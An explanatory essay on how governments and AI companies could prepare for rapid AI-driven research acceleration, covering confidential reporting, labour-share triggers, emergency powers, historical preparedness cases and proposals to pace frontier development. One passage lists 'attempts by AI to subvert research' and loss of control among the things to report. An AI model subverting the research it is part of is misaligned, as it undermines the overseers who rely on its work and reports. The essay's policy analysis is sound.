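The first signs of an intelligence explosion would probably appear inside AI companies, which use their newest systems themselves before releasing them. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore want governments to consider requiring these companies to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors. Companies would report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, how they supervise AI in important research decisions, and what incidents it causes. Existing rules, including those in California, New York and the European Union, either do not adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or do not specify which figures to report.

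Secrecy is the main obstacle. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company.

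A permanent duty on companies to report confidentially would be more useful than a single subpoena, because officials could compare companies and follow changes over time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures and identifies four as promising for confidential reports to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies use their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. The public could not check confidential figures, so outside auditors would need the right to say publicly whether they agreed with a company's conclusions.

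### When has AI done half the work?

Reports help only if someone acts on them, and gradual change makes it easy to keep delaying. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, a measurable event that starts a prepared response. Their example is AI automating 50% of machine-learning researchers' labour.

"Half the labour" can mean several things. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours choosing and interpreting experiments, and AI takes over all the coding. AI then does half the labour, measured by the researcher's old schedule. But code now takes little effort to produce, so the researcher asks for ten times as much and spends all 40 hours on experiments. Measured by how long people would need to do the same work, AI does 200 of the 240 hours, or 83%.

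In a July note on why lines of code might overstate research gains, METR (2026) suggests that AI may be producing low-stakes code only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. If the extra code in the example is a tenth as valuable as the original 20 hours' worth, AI's share falls back to 49%.

Company figures disagree about whether AI has reached 50%, because they count different things.

| Company and measure | Latest value | Past 50%? |
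|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: approved code that AI wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Yes |
| Anthropic: research work in which AI at least collaborates | Over 90% (August 2026) | Yes |
| Anthropic: research work that AI leads | 26% (August 2026) | No |
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finish unaided | 46% (October 2026) | Nearly |

The 26% comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, and Claude rated each one on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The result measures how independently AI works, which may differ from how much human labour it saves.

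The 46%, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is the success rate for tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they handed over 30% of their work and AI finished 46% of that, it would do about 14% of the total, compared with about 37% if they handed over 80%. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the rate ranges from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers started giving agents harder tasks, the success rate could fall even as AI took over more of their work.

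A fixed list of tasks would be a better basis for the trigger. Auditors could record what researchers did in 2024 and how many hours each task took, then check every year how many of those hours AI could save without lowering quality. They could test this by assigning some tasks at random to people working without AI. The list would go out of date as research changed, and a commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls AI's share of the work a nearly useless measure for that reason. Auditors should also report coding separately from choosing what to study, because AI could otherwise pass 50% through coding alone.

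### Is 50% too early or too late?

If AI did half of the old tasks instantly and people did the rest, research labour would go at most twice as fast. AI progress would speed up less, because it also depends on computing power. The guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that labour has to go about five times as fast for progress to double, which would require AI to do about 80% of the old work. The guess in METR's July note is 3.5 times, or about 71%. On either guess, a 50% trigger would give some warning before progress doubled.

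However, the pace of progress at Anthropic may already have doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks on their assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If they are right, the doubling happened while AI led much less than half of Anthropic's research, so a trigger set at AI leading 50% of the research would come too late.

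Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it has already done so. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set its most serious threshold for self-improving AI much higher, at a fivefold speed-up.

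METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. With such a wide range, people could argue for months about whether the pace had doubled. Measures that take little effort, such as extra reporting and an exercise, could start when the top of the range crosses the threshold, and more demanding ones only when the central estimate does. Better tests would help too, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

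Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Loss is more precise than a staff survey, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect skills that models learn in the later stage, such as writing code. A company could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

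Automation figures do not yet lead to any particular action. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the companies that publish them have not said which values would trigger limits.

### Plans, laws and payments

Chan and colleagues want governments to keep emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They also recommend war games, and procedures agreed with data centre operators for pausing particular AI research. Private groups such as Intelligence Rising already run such war games.

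An exercise achieves little if nobody acts on the results. In October 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. By June 2020 the government had fully dealt with only eight of the exercise's 22 lessons. But officials had drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in six days.

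Legislators could prepare for AI in the same way, by debating emergency powers now and leaving them unused until a trigger is met. A government that wanted the powers might claim too readily that the trigger had been met, so an independent body should have to confirm the claim, and the powers should expire after a short time. Legislators would also need to revise the draft law every year, because one written for the AI of 2026 might not fit later systems.

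Income support can already start automatically. American states pay 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefit when the share of covered workers claiming benefits reaches 5% and is at least 120% of its average at the same time in the previous two years. The comparison with earlier years makes this poor protection against lasting job losses. If the share jumped to 10% and stayed there for two years, it would have to reach 12% for the extra benefits to continue. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had to let states use an earlier year for the comparison.

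In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Unemployment crossed that line in the summer of 2024 without a recession. An occasional false alarm is tolerable, since the payments would still help some people who needed them. It would be worse to miss displaced workers who had found badly paid jobs. The unemployment rate doesn't count them, so a trigger for AI job losses should also track earnings.

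Poorer countries may have less money for such payments and less influence over AI companies. In *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, Rosman (2026) urges South Africa to stress-test its economic policies and develop its own capacity to evaluate AI.

### People and access

To help officials keep up, MacAskill and Moorhouse would relax the rules on using AI for sensitive work, train staff, and arrange confidentiality agreements with AI companies for future models. They would also pay experts more and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications.

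An American top-secret clearance often takes more than half a year, so an expert hired at the start of a crisis might not be allowed to read classified evidence until it was over. Governments can recruit specialists, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, but keeping them is harder because the companies they examine can pay much more. Governments could supplement these staff with a reserve of academics who already have clearance and take part in a yearly exercise.

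Chan and colleagues want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise want many groups to keep access to the best systems, but without dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons. People can already buy access to powerful models, but AI companies keep stronger ones for internal use. Spreading chip production among countries takes longer than widening access to AI. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its Arizona factory in May 2020, and large-scale production began there more than four years later.

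### Has preparation worked before?

The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. The table compares some of its scores with the World Health Organization's 2022 estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic.

| Country | Score in 2019 | Rank | Excess deaths per 100,000 people a year, 2020–21 |
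|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 1 | 140 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 2 | 109 |
| Australia | 75.5 | 4 | −28 |
| Japan | 59.8 | 21 | −8 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 35 | −28 |
| Peru | 49.2 | 49 | 437 |

The two countries ranked highest for pandemic preparedness did badly during COVID-19, while New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected. Australia and New Zealand are islands that could close their borders, so good planning alone does not explain their results. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared 177 countries and found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

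Preparation was still of some use. After allowing for differences in age and for unreported deaths, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found in BMJ Global Health that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, although the United States was an exception. The index counted laboratories and plans, but it could not predict whether leaders would use them or people would cooperate. Similarly, a country with excellent AI evaluators could still do badly if its president ignored them.

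The year 2000 computer problem is a more encouraging case. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. A congressional subcommittee publicly graded American agencies on their progress, and a 1998 law gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about their readiness. There were few serious failures. In one, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

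Some of the money was probably wasted, since Italy and Russia prepared much less and also had few problems. But those two countries relied less on computers and could use repairs that others had already developed.

The year 2000 problem was also much easier to prepare for. Everyone knew the date, and programmers could set a computer's clock forward to see what failed. An intelligence explosion has no known date, and nobody can test a government against AI that does not exist yet. Public grades and legal protection for honest reporting would still help society prepare for AI, because they do not depend on knowing when the danger will come.

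### Buying time

Slowing AI progress could give people time to finish these preparations. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had also said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that society and alignment research could keep up. The tools would take time to develop, so they are worth preparing now even if nobody wants to slow down yet.

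In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a more specific delay, in which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

If a company produced a much stronger model every 120 days, adding a 75-day wait each time would cut its output from about three models a year to just under two. Ninety days is long enough to test a model, hold an exercise or vote on a law that has already been drafted, but not to train inspectors or build a chip factory, so the wait would help an unprepared government much less.

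MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a country with a large lead could slow down during the fastest period, and that required safety tests would also slow progress. They warn that such rules would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they would help countries that ignored them. They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it has less room for sudden improvement and its peak is slower. This is risky because it gives up preparation time, and the peak may not turn out to be slower.

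David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). This means that rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a start-up can. But the waiting period would mainly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so the plan is unlikely to be a plot against them, but all three companies could still benefit from keeping newcomers out. Congress could reduce that danger by exempting companies well behind the leaders, letting the government choose the evaluators, and making the rule expire unless legislators renewed it.
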